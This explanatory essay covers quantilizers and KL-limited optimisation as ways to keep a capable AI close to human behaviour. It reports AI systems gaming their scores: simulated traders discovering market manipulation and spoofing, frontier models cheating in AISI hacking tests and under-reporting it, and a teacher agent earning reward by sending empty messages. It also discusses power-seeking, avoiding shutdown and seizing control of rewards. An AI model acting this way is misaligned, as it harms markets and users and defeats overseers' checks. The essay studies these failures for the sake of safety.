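# Limiting the actions a capable AI may choose from, and what the limits do to its performance

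## Why the highest-scoring option is often the dangerous one

Each thing an AI system could do on someone's behalf is an *option*, and the options it may choose from make up its *option set*. An option can be as small as buying a hundred shares this morning or as large as a plan for the whole year. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation the system might meet.

Decision theorists compare options using a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Few actions have certain results, so they multiply the number for each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products to get the action's *expected utility*. For example, a plan with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 4 has an expected utility of 3. An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that calculates this for every option and chooses the one with the highest total. AI researchers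 commonly use it as their model of an ideal agent, and with the right utility function it would be hard to improve on.

The utility function that engineers can write down is never quite right, and a capable maximiser tends to find the options where the error is large. One family of proposals responds by limiting the AI's options, so that it acts like a competent person performing well.

### A maximiser on the stock market

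The usual example comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, describes an AI that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the operator scores the AI by its account balance, it can raise its score by buying undervalued companies, or by betting on a crash and then causing one. If the crash would make more money, an AI that maximises its score will choose it, even without any ill will, because nothing in the score counts against a crash.

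The *true utility* of an option is how good its outcome is by the operator's standards, including everything the operator would object to but never thought to mention. Its *proxy utility* is its score under the utility function the operator gives the AI, which only approximates the true utility. An option's *hidden cost* is its proxy utility minus its true utility. If the crash plan has a proxy utility of 100 for the profit and a true utility of −1,000 for the ruined pensions, its hidden cost is 1,100.

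This quantity often goes by other names. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls its average over a policy's choices the signed proxy gap, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order. Wahi also points out that a hidden drawback shared equally by every option does not affect which option ranks highest, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Hidden drawbacks cause trouble when they differ enough between options to put a bad one on top.

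Trading programs have found such options in simulation. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) trained a trader with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines the better-performing rules. The search settled on market manipulation as the best strategy, though the trader's builder had not intended this. It could do so only because the simulated prices responded to the trader's own orders. A trader that learns by backtesting, which means replaying old prices that its orders cannot move, would never discover that manipulation is profitable. So a better model of the world made the harmful option available, even though the scoring stayed the same. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) recounts a similar result by Byrd from 2022, in which a profit-seeking agent arrived at spoofing,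 which means faking demand by placing orders it will cancel. US law has banned spoofing since 2010.

These were small agents in artificial markets, but regulators take the possibility seriously. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) covers the use of AI in trading. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, it says that models might learn that episodes of market stress raise their profits, and then act to make them more likely. This is very close to Taylor's example.

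The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave large general-purpose models of 2026 hacking tests in which they had to find a hidden "flag" while staying inside stated limits. It counted any shortcut that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. None of these models is a strict maximiser, and AISI found no cheating in most runs. But the models do consider forbidden shortcuts, and a developer cannot rely on them to report taking one.

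### Two ways a score fails at the top

*Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split it into four mechanisms. Two of them, which they call regressional and extremal, need nothing more than someone choosing options by their score. (The other two involve tampering with the causes of the score, or an opponent who games it.)

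*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the score equals the true value plus random noise. An option can get the top score by being good or by having a lucky error, and the top option usually has some of both. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give a simple example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each is estimated with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect the true value to be 0.85 lower than the estimate. This gap grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options it is around two standard deviations.

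Smith and Winkler's remedy is to state in advance how true values and errors are likely to vary, then use Bayes' rule to lower the estimates. If true values and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, the best guess at an option's true value is half its score, so an option that scores 4 is probably worth about 2. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The maximiser still picks the best bet available but gets less value than the score indicated, so ordinary noise is no reason to forbid the top option.

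That comfort depends on the errors being *light-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are vanishingly rare, as they are under a bell curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are less rare, as very large fortunes are among personal fortunes. An enormous score is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from enormous value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed error some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores while delivering no more true utility than the starting model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, found by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which selecting harder on the proxy lowers the expected true value. Which case applies is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues measured the learned scoring models that developers use to train chatbots and found errors consistent with light tails,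 though they expect that future sources of reward could be different.

*Extremal* Goodhart is the more serious problem for a capable AI. The score tracks the true value well in the range where people checked it, but selection then pushes the system outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can fail. The designers may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. An account balance is a fair measure of a trader's skill within the range of returns that human traders get, but a tenfold increase in an afternoon probably reflects something other than skill.

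In principle, Bayes' rule could handle this as well. An agent with correct beliefs about how its score fails at the extremes would discount the extreme options and could go on maximising. Those beliefs would be hard to obtain, because the highest-scoring options are often untried, so the designers have the least data about the options a maximiser would choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two forms of Goodhart's law to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. It also suggests that keeping to typical outputs would avoid the problem, since only hard optimisation moves beyond them.

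Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem about this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. They assume that the great majority of possible outcomes are worth close to nothing by the designers' standards, while the current world is worth a good deal more. The maximiser then ends in catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour, by contrast, is safe. An agent making random changes to an energy grid's software, for example, would struggle to get even one accepted, and wrecking the grid takes skill. How worrying the theorem is depends on whether real outcomes are distributed as the model assumes and on how close real systems come to full maximisation. In the same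 model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

### Five options

Wahi illustrates all of this with a small set of numbers describing five possible outputs of a language model. They could equally describe five things a trader might do. The descriptions below are only meant to make the numbers easier to keep in mind.

| Option | For instance | Probability that a human picks it | True utility | Proxy utility | Hidden cost |
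|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Leave the money in cash | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | Buy an index fund | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | Research and buy sound companies | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | Borrow heavily and bet on one share | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| e | Push up a price with fake orders | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The maximiser picks option e, which has the highest score, 1.00, but a true utility of 0.10. An agent that ignored the scores and picked at random using the human's probabilities would average 0.3085, about three times as much. The best option is c, with a true utility of 0.90.

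This proxy is fairly good by ordinary standards. Over the human's own choices, its average is 0.3002 against a true average of 0.3085, and its correlation with true utility is 0.93. A designer who tested it on ordinary human behaviour would be pleased with it. The two options with serious hidden harm turn up in only 4 draws out of 100, but a maximiser picks the worse of them.

The damage also depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose it draws several options at random from the human's probabilities and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In Wahi's calculation, average true utility rises well above a single random pick's, peaking at about 0.680 with eight draws. With a hundred draws it is down to 0.29, which is worse than a single random pick, and it keeps falling towards 0.100 as the number of draws grows.

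The table makes random choice look safer than it is, because Wahi's scale runs from zero to one and so cannot represent a disaster. If the true utility of option e were −100, as for a market crash, the random agent's average would fall to −0.19, because it picks e one time in two hundred. That is still far better than the maximiser's −100, but an agent that copies people risks repeating the worst things they occasionally do.

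### Allowing only what a good human might do

The proposal is therefore to let the AI choose only among actions a good human might take on a good day. It starts with a *reference distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, usually a human, would take each action. The third column of the table is an example, in which option c has a probability of 0.16.

MIRI's announcement illustrates the benefit with an AI that must reduce cancer rates. Making sure that people die of some other illness first may score very well, but hardly anyone trying to cure cancer would do it, so a system tied to the reference distribution is unlikely to do it either. The designers don't have to foresee the trick and write a rule against it, but they do have to assume that human behaviour does little hidden harm on average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* formalises this assumption with a cost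 function that is unknown but whose average under the reference distribution stays below a fixed bound.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a system that carries out one action drawn from the reference distribution is just doing what a good human would do. To be worth building, the system has to do better, so it still has to use the score, but carefully.

Designers can limit the option set in three ways. A *lower cutoff* discards options whose score is too low to be worth taking. The best-known example is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of human actions. An *upper cutoff* discards options whose score is too high to trust. In the table, an upper cutoff at 0.90 removes d and e, so even a maximiser would choose c. A cutoff at 0.95 leaves d, which has a true utility of 0.40, so the benefit depends on knowing roughly where the score becomes unreliable.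 The third way ignores the score and uses a formula called an impact measure to discard options that change the world too much or give the AI too much power over it.

The designers first choose the reference distribution, then discard the low-scoring options and decide whether to discard the very highest-scoring or high-impact ones too. They rescale the probabilities of the remaining options. Next, they have to make the method work for tasks with many steps, where small departures from human behaviour can add up. Finally, they have to test whether the result is still safe and useful.

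The rescaling is called *renormalisation*. Once some options are gone, the remaining probabilities no longer sum to one, so we divide each by their total. If option a is removed, the other four probabilities sum to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles each of them, so c goes from 0.16 to 0.32.

The *density ratio* of an option is how many times as likely the restricted agent is to choose it as the reference distribution is. In that example, the ratio is 2 for every surviving option. For the unrestricted maximiser, the ratio for option e is 200, because it always takes that option and the human takes it once in two hundred times. A cap on the ratio limits how much more likely the agent can be to repeat a rare human mistake. If no option has a ratio above 2, the agent is at most twice as likely as the human to choose a disastrous one.

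*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses the whole comparison into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the restricted agent's own choices:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_i \pi(i)\,\ln\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the restricted agent's distribution and $\pi_0$ is the reference distribution. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Discarding option a gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the maximiser has a divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3.

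KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while one dangerous option becomes much more likely. If the probability of option e rises from 0.005 to 0.05 and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.07, although the agent now cheats ten times as often. A smaller divergence also doesn't always mean that the proxy overstates the true value by less. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. The average overestimate starts at 0.33. Shifting the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 reduces it to 0.15, with a divergence of 0.280. Shifting them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 raises it to 0.40, with a divergence of only 0.013.

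## Choosing the reference distribution of human actions

Nobody can write down the reference distribution for a real task, so designers have to get it from recordings of people at work, a model trained to imitate people, or a language model prompted to act as a good and capable person.

Mistakes in the reference distribution carry through to later stages. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution can make an option up to 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If the distribution gives a disastrous option too much probability, the quantilizer can multiply that error by up to the same factor.

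### Recordings and imitators

Recordings are the easiest source to trust, because a person did everything in them. They also capture skills that nobody knows how to write as a formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. If the recordings include scores, as when people play a video game, building a quantilizer is almost trivial. One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that designers can train a model on such data and then ask it for behaviour with a score in the top 5% of the training data.

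But recordings only cover situations that somebody was in, and a trader's recordings don't include tomorrow's market. An imitator fills the gap by guessing what the person would have done. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, learns to predict the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator observed. *Physical AI* explains that its weakness is that small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. For example, a robot that grips a cup slightly off-centre ends up with a tilted cup, which it may never have seen anyone handle. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell on the resulting error. If the imitator errs at a rate ε per action in situations the demonstrator meets, its error over a task of *T* steps can be as large as *T*²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

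An imitator can also be too accurate. A very good model of one person might predict that person's next action with near certainty, which leaves a quantilizer nothing to choose between. People often fail to take a good action only because it didn't occur to them, so the designers could vary irrelevant details, such as the order of the choices, the temperature of the room or a word the person has just thought of, and collect the actions that result. They would have to make sure that the details really are irrelevant to the choice, as the temperature of the room is not when someone is deciding whether to put on a jacket.

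### Prompting for a good and capable person

Language models already imitate many people. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training one on human text, then prompting it with a statement that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and that a description of its plan follows. Each continuation is one draw from the reference distribution. An AI that carries out a single draw is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

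To get more out of the model, the designers can ask for someone good and extremely capable, or draw many plans and keep the best. Jermyn thinks both methods make the system more dangerous roughly to the extent that they make it more powerful. The model might imitate someone who thinks he is good but isn't. It might imitate a brilliant biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier, though Jermyn regards that as a problem with giving anybody more capability. As the selection gets stricter, the winning plan could come from a biologist more capable than any now alive, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

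*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect something like the deceptive AI. A model that predicts text has to infer what sort of author probably wrote it. Suppose we ask such a model for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 such a game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same can happen with research or business plans as AI gets better at them. As an invented example, suppose AIs write 1% of the documents of some kind, and an AI's document is a thousand times as likely as a human's to be outstanding. Then about 91% of the outstanding documents come from AIs. Asking for quality in the prompt and selecting for it afterwards therefore both shift the model's output toward what an AI would write.

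Hubinger and colleagues found a hint of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. It wrote an article about the future of AI and, at the end, credited the article to an AI writer. When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it gave a human name. They caution that OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

They also found that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the output. GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution when the title was "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model produced a purported solution. They could not tell whether this was its best attempt or just an imitation of such a report.

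One proposal is to ask the predictor for what humans doing difficult work would produce in a world without advanced AI. But if humans would hardly ever produce the result unaided, a good predictor may still assign a higher probability to an AI author, even if it was never trained on text by a dangerous AI.

One of Jermyn's readers replied that the trade-off between power and safety matters less than whether the training data are safe. Another suggested asking only for a *pretty good* biologist and feeding the results back into training, so that the model's output for "pretty good" improves over time. Jermyn preferred this to asking for a superhuman biologist directly, but he thought that a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

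### Why the way of counting options matters

If designers skip the human data and give every action on a list the same weight, the result depends on how they write the list. With the five trading options of the earlier example, placing fake orders would get a weight of one in five, which is forty times its human probability of 0.005. If the list instead had a separate entry for faking orders in each of 96 companies, 96 of its 100 entries would be fake orders. Because those entries have the highest score, a quantilizer that keeps any fraction up to 96% of the list would fake orders every time.

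Human probabilities don't have this problem. If a person fakes orders once in two hundred times, splitting that action into 96 versions divides the 0.005 probability among them without changing the total. An AI could think up thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan without making a human any more likely to carry out one of them.

A more principled way to cover every strategy is to write each one as a computer program and give every string of bits the same probability. If the strings are 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores everything after the program ends, a 20-bit program begins one string in every 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and all of those strings do the same thing. So this distribution has trivial variants too, and the shortest programs have the most.

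A quantilizer using this distribution is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/*q*) bits. That limit is about 10 bits when *q* is one in a thousand and about 20 when it is one in a million. The equivalence holds up to a constant number of bits that doesn't depend on *q*.

The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimiser if it keeps only a small enough top fraction, *q*, of the distribution. Copies of the best strategy that an optimiser could write in *n* bits make up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution. If *q* is 2⁻ⁿ, everything the quantilizer can pick is either one of those copies or at least as good. If the encoding is less tidy than this one, *q* has to be smaller by a constant factor.

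*The optimiser does at least as well as the quantilizer.* Let a fixed pseudo-random generator produce a numbered sequence of strategies from the same distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none of the first 8 × 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ is about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000, so the number of the first one that is almost certainly fits into *n* + 3 bits. A fixed number of extra bits encodes the generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy with that number. An optimiser with that many bits in total can therefore specify a strategy that the quantilizer might well have picked, and it outputs something else only if that is better.

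This assumes that strategies are written in a language that can call such a generator, or that the world allows something equivalent, such as walking to a computer and typing in a program. It also leaves out the size of the constant. If the generator and the instructions take 200 bits, the second half implies very little about a 10-bit quantilizer.

Still, it is a serious objection to quantilizing over programs. If we wouldn't trust a superintelligent optimiser just because its messages were short, we shouldn't trust this quantilizer either. The objection doesn't carry over to a distribution of real human actions, because its first half holds only if every *n*-bit strategy has a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ. People don't behave like randomly chosen programs. The probability that a person would choose a short, ruthless strategy can be practically zero, and then even a very strict quantilizer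 is unlikely to select it.

### Quantilizers and power-seeking

Uniform distributions have another drawback, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) demonstrate with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a ghost can kill Pac-Man now, or he can survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. If these three endings are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser keeps Pac-Man alive in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three endings require survival. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking because staying alive keeps more outcomes within reach. Avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources might do the same for a real AI.

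In this example, a quantilizer with a uniform distribution over endings and a *q* of two thirds chooses between the best two with equal probability. It always survives in the two orders that rank death last and survives half the time in the other four, which averages to two thirds, the same as for the maximiser. An agent that ignored the utilities and picked an ending at random would also survive two thirds of the time. Weaker optimisation hasn't reduced the tendency to survive, because that tendency comes from how many endings the agent survives in and how many it dies in.

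Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for cases where the larger set of outcomes contains *n* copies of the smaller one. For any utility function, at least *n* times as many of its rearrangements lead the quantilizer to favour the larger set as the smaller one. The same holds for agents that draw several outcomes at random and keep the best, and even for agents that try to minimise utility.

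The theorem counts rearrangements of a utility function, but developers don't choose goals by randomly rearranging one. It also requires a uniform distribution over outcomes. Seizing control of a company would keep many options open for an ordinary employee, but very few employees try it, and a reference distribution based on employees would reflect that. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use human data, and an argument only against quantilizers that don't.

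### What an imitator can't rule out

Designers never have the human distribution itself, only a model of it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that relying on a model brings back the problem with programs. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns to act in ways that get more reward. Chatbot developers commonly combine RL with a limit or penalty on the agent's KL divergence from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict human text. Quantilizing is closely related to this method.

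The difficulty arises because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the *human from the imitator* small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever the human does. Safety depends on the divergence of the *agent from the human*, which is large if the agent does things the human wouldn't. Suppose a human never places fake orders, but the imitator can't be sure of this and gives them a probability of 1%. The human's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human, because the agent sometimes places fake orders.

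An imitator shouldn't avoid this problem by giving unfamiliar actions zero probability, because in a new situation it can't reliably predict what the human would do and should spread probability over many actions. If it simply samples its actions from its own predictions, it will rarely take the strange ones, but an optimiser will search for those that score highly on its objective.

Cohen and colleagues study how bad this can get using an idealised imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator considers every program that might describe the human's behaviour. A program of length *L* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more, and programs lose weight as they make poor predictions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that specifies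 it.

Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent with utility function *U*, at the moment when some event *E* happens for the first time. Pick any value *v* below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve. Then there is a policy π that achieves more than *v*, and whose total divergence from the imitator ξ over the whole of the agent's remaining life is limited. In bits, which are logarithms to base 2,

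$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))$$

Here *d* is a constant that covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, and ξ(*h*) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. If the utility function is "add up the rewards" and the event is easy to describe, the terms for *U* and *E* are small. The last term, which is harder to interpret, is there because the search needs a target. Choosing a *v* that makes the product a simple number often makes this term smaller.

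The proof takes any program that the imitator considers and adds an instruction: behave as before until *E* happens, then search for a policy worth more than *v* and follow it. The new program is longer by Δ bits, the sum on the right-hand side above, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs make identical predictions until *E* happens, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. When *E* does happen, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on the hypothesis that the human will now turn into an optimiser. If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent that makes this switch adds at most Δ bits to its divergence from the imitator, and the optimising it does afterwards adds no more.

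The agent can also wait for something new to happen, imitating the human until then so that it uses none of its allowed divergence. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the process that rewards it. Under the theorem, it could do this even if none of the people it learned from would ever have done so.

More training data barely helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and affects it only by making simple events less likely to be new. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that first happened in your second month of life. The improvement is slow because, by their Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact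 that reaching time step *T* is always unprecedented. However late it is, there are still later steps whose numbers have very short descriptions, as 10 to the power of 1,000 does.

This proof alone gives little cause for practical concern, because the agent will be switched off long before step 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The problem matters in practice if simple new events occur while the agent is in use. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

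The theorem also has consequences for quantilizers. If at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight is on near-optimal policies, then a quantilizer that chooses among whole policies with a *q* of 2^(−Δ) or less will pick only near-optimal ones, as in the first half of the argument about programs. A milder quantilizer is better protected. If it keeps the top 1%, it can diverge from the imitator by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, in a single choice, and a program that searches for optimal policies is surely longer than that. But the bits add up over repeated choices, so this protection may not last.

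Replacing KL divergence with another distance measure may make things worse. Cohen and colleagues consider limiting the total variation distance, which lets the agent move at most a fixed amount of probability from some actions to others. They prove that the agent then raises the probability only of actions that are optimal by its flawed utility function, even if its model of the human is perfect. KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible for the base model stays impossible for the agent.

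### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art among base language models at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the base model for the teacher. Each time the student replied, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. A conversation lasted 256 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models work with.

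Developers usually charge the agent a fixed price for each unit of divergence. Cohen and colleagues had trouble finding a price that worked. Once the agent discovered a very rewarding strategy it ignored the price, and at a price high enough to prevent this it learned nothing. So they built the agent in a way that gave it a fixed budget of divergence for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so 10 nats is about 14 bits.)

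The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to get an empty reply from the student, which the rating model scores at a neutral 0.5. These exchanges take up almost no space, so the agent can collect many such rewards. The first few empty messages used much of the agent's budget, but Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and those agents stayed silent less reliably.

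Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex and unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

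The agent with more freedom to optimise lost every comparison. The result was a bad teacher rather than a catastrophe. Its budget of ten nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its budget was supposed to allow. They didn't measure how often this happens, though, and text from the web may include broken transcripts with many empty turns. In that case Mixtral was imitating bad data accurately, and the designers would have the same problem for a different reason.

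They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens without increasing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent with 10 nats, and they were more frequent with 20. Once the agent has used the divergence it needs to switch to empty messages, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

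The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple, because silence was a simple strategy for reasons specific to this reward. Mixtral is also not a Solomonoff inductor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and argue that if something goes wrong for an ideally careful reasoner, we should expect it to go wrong for real systems as they become more careful.

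### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is a different kind of imitator, from the earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

Suppose two models of a trader are equally plausible:

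| | Hold | Buy | Fake orders | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.025 | |
| Cautious imitator (minimum) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ordinary imitator assigns fake orders a probability of 0.025, which an optimiser can exploit. The cautious imitator assigns them zero probability because, under one plausible model, the human would never fake an order.

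A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely as it, itself included. If the designers set α below δ times the initial weight of the true model of the human, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model never leaves the set. As long as it remains, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. An agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so a budget that limits the first also limits the second. The ordinary imitator couldn't give this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

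The obvious drawback is that the imitator has to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so the probability must shrink towards zero. They illustrate this with an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of her, and a client quits after receiving recommendations that clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a restaurant in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the steps where there was something to decide.

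Half a million models is tiny compared with the number of possible models of a person, and nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator at a useful scale. Training several imitators and taking the minimum might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the imitators cover every important possibility. To set α, the designers also have to guess the true model's starting weight. The imitator will ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, when the human may have the least time or knowledge to answer.

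In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another answered that if we know enough to extend our judgements of reward to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour to it as well. The first reader thought we could extend judgements of reward further, since we would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps made no sense as things we might do. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best a superhuman AI could achieve.

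Another comment compared the silent teacher to *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In both cases an optimiser finds the worst point within a small permitted distance. The commenter suggested checking that an AI's output looks normal in summary as well as token by token, since a conversation full of empty messages would have a very odd summary. The idea is sensible, but the commenter did not test it.

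The paper appeared at a conference in July 2025 as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), with its main claims unchanged. Cohen and Hutter have since defended imitation without an added optimiser in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments that it would. They note that most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the danger comes from the optimiser and not from the imitator alone.

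Their position depends on what the imitated humans would do. We have no recordings of anyone who suddenly gained the power to rule over everybody else, and some people would probably use that power. An imitator with far more power than its demonstrators ever had would have to extrapolate from their behaviour in the situation where its own behaviour matters most.

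## Keeping only the top fraction of human actions

Once the designers have a reference distribution they trust, they want an agent that does better than a typical draw from it. Taylor's quantilizer takes the reference distribution, the proxy utility and a number *q* between 0 and 1, and chooses an action in four steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy utility.
2. Go down the ranking, keeping actions until their human probabilities add up to *q*. If the last one would take the total past *q*, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
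3. Discard everything else and divide each remaining probability by *q*, so that they sum to one.
4. Pick an action at random using the new probabilities.

With the five trading options from earlier and a *q* of 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring options until their human probabilities add up to 0.1. Placing fake orders scores highest and has a probability of 0.005. Betting borrowed money on one share comes next and adds 0.035, which brings the total to 0.04. Researching and buying sound companies has a probability of 0.16, but only 0.06 of that fits within the limit. After dividing by 0.1, the quantilizer places fake orders 5% of the time, bets borrowed money on one share 35% of the time and buys sound companies 60% of the time. It never holds cash or buys the index fund.

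With a *q* of 1, the quantilizer imitates the human, and as *q* shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the human might take. Even that agent differs from an unrestricted maximiser, because it can't take any action that has zero probability under the human distribution.

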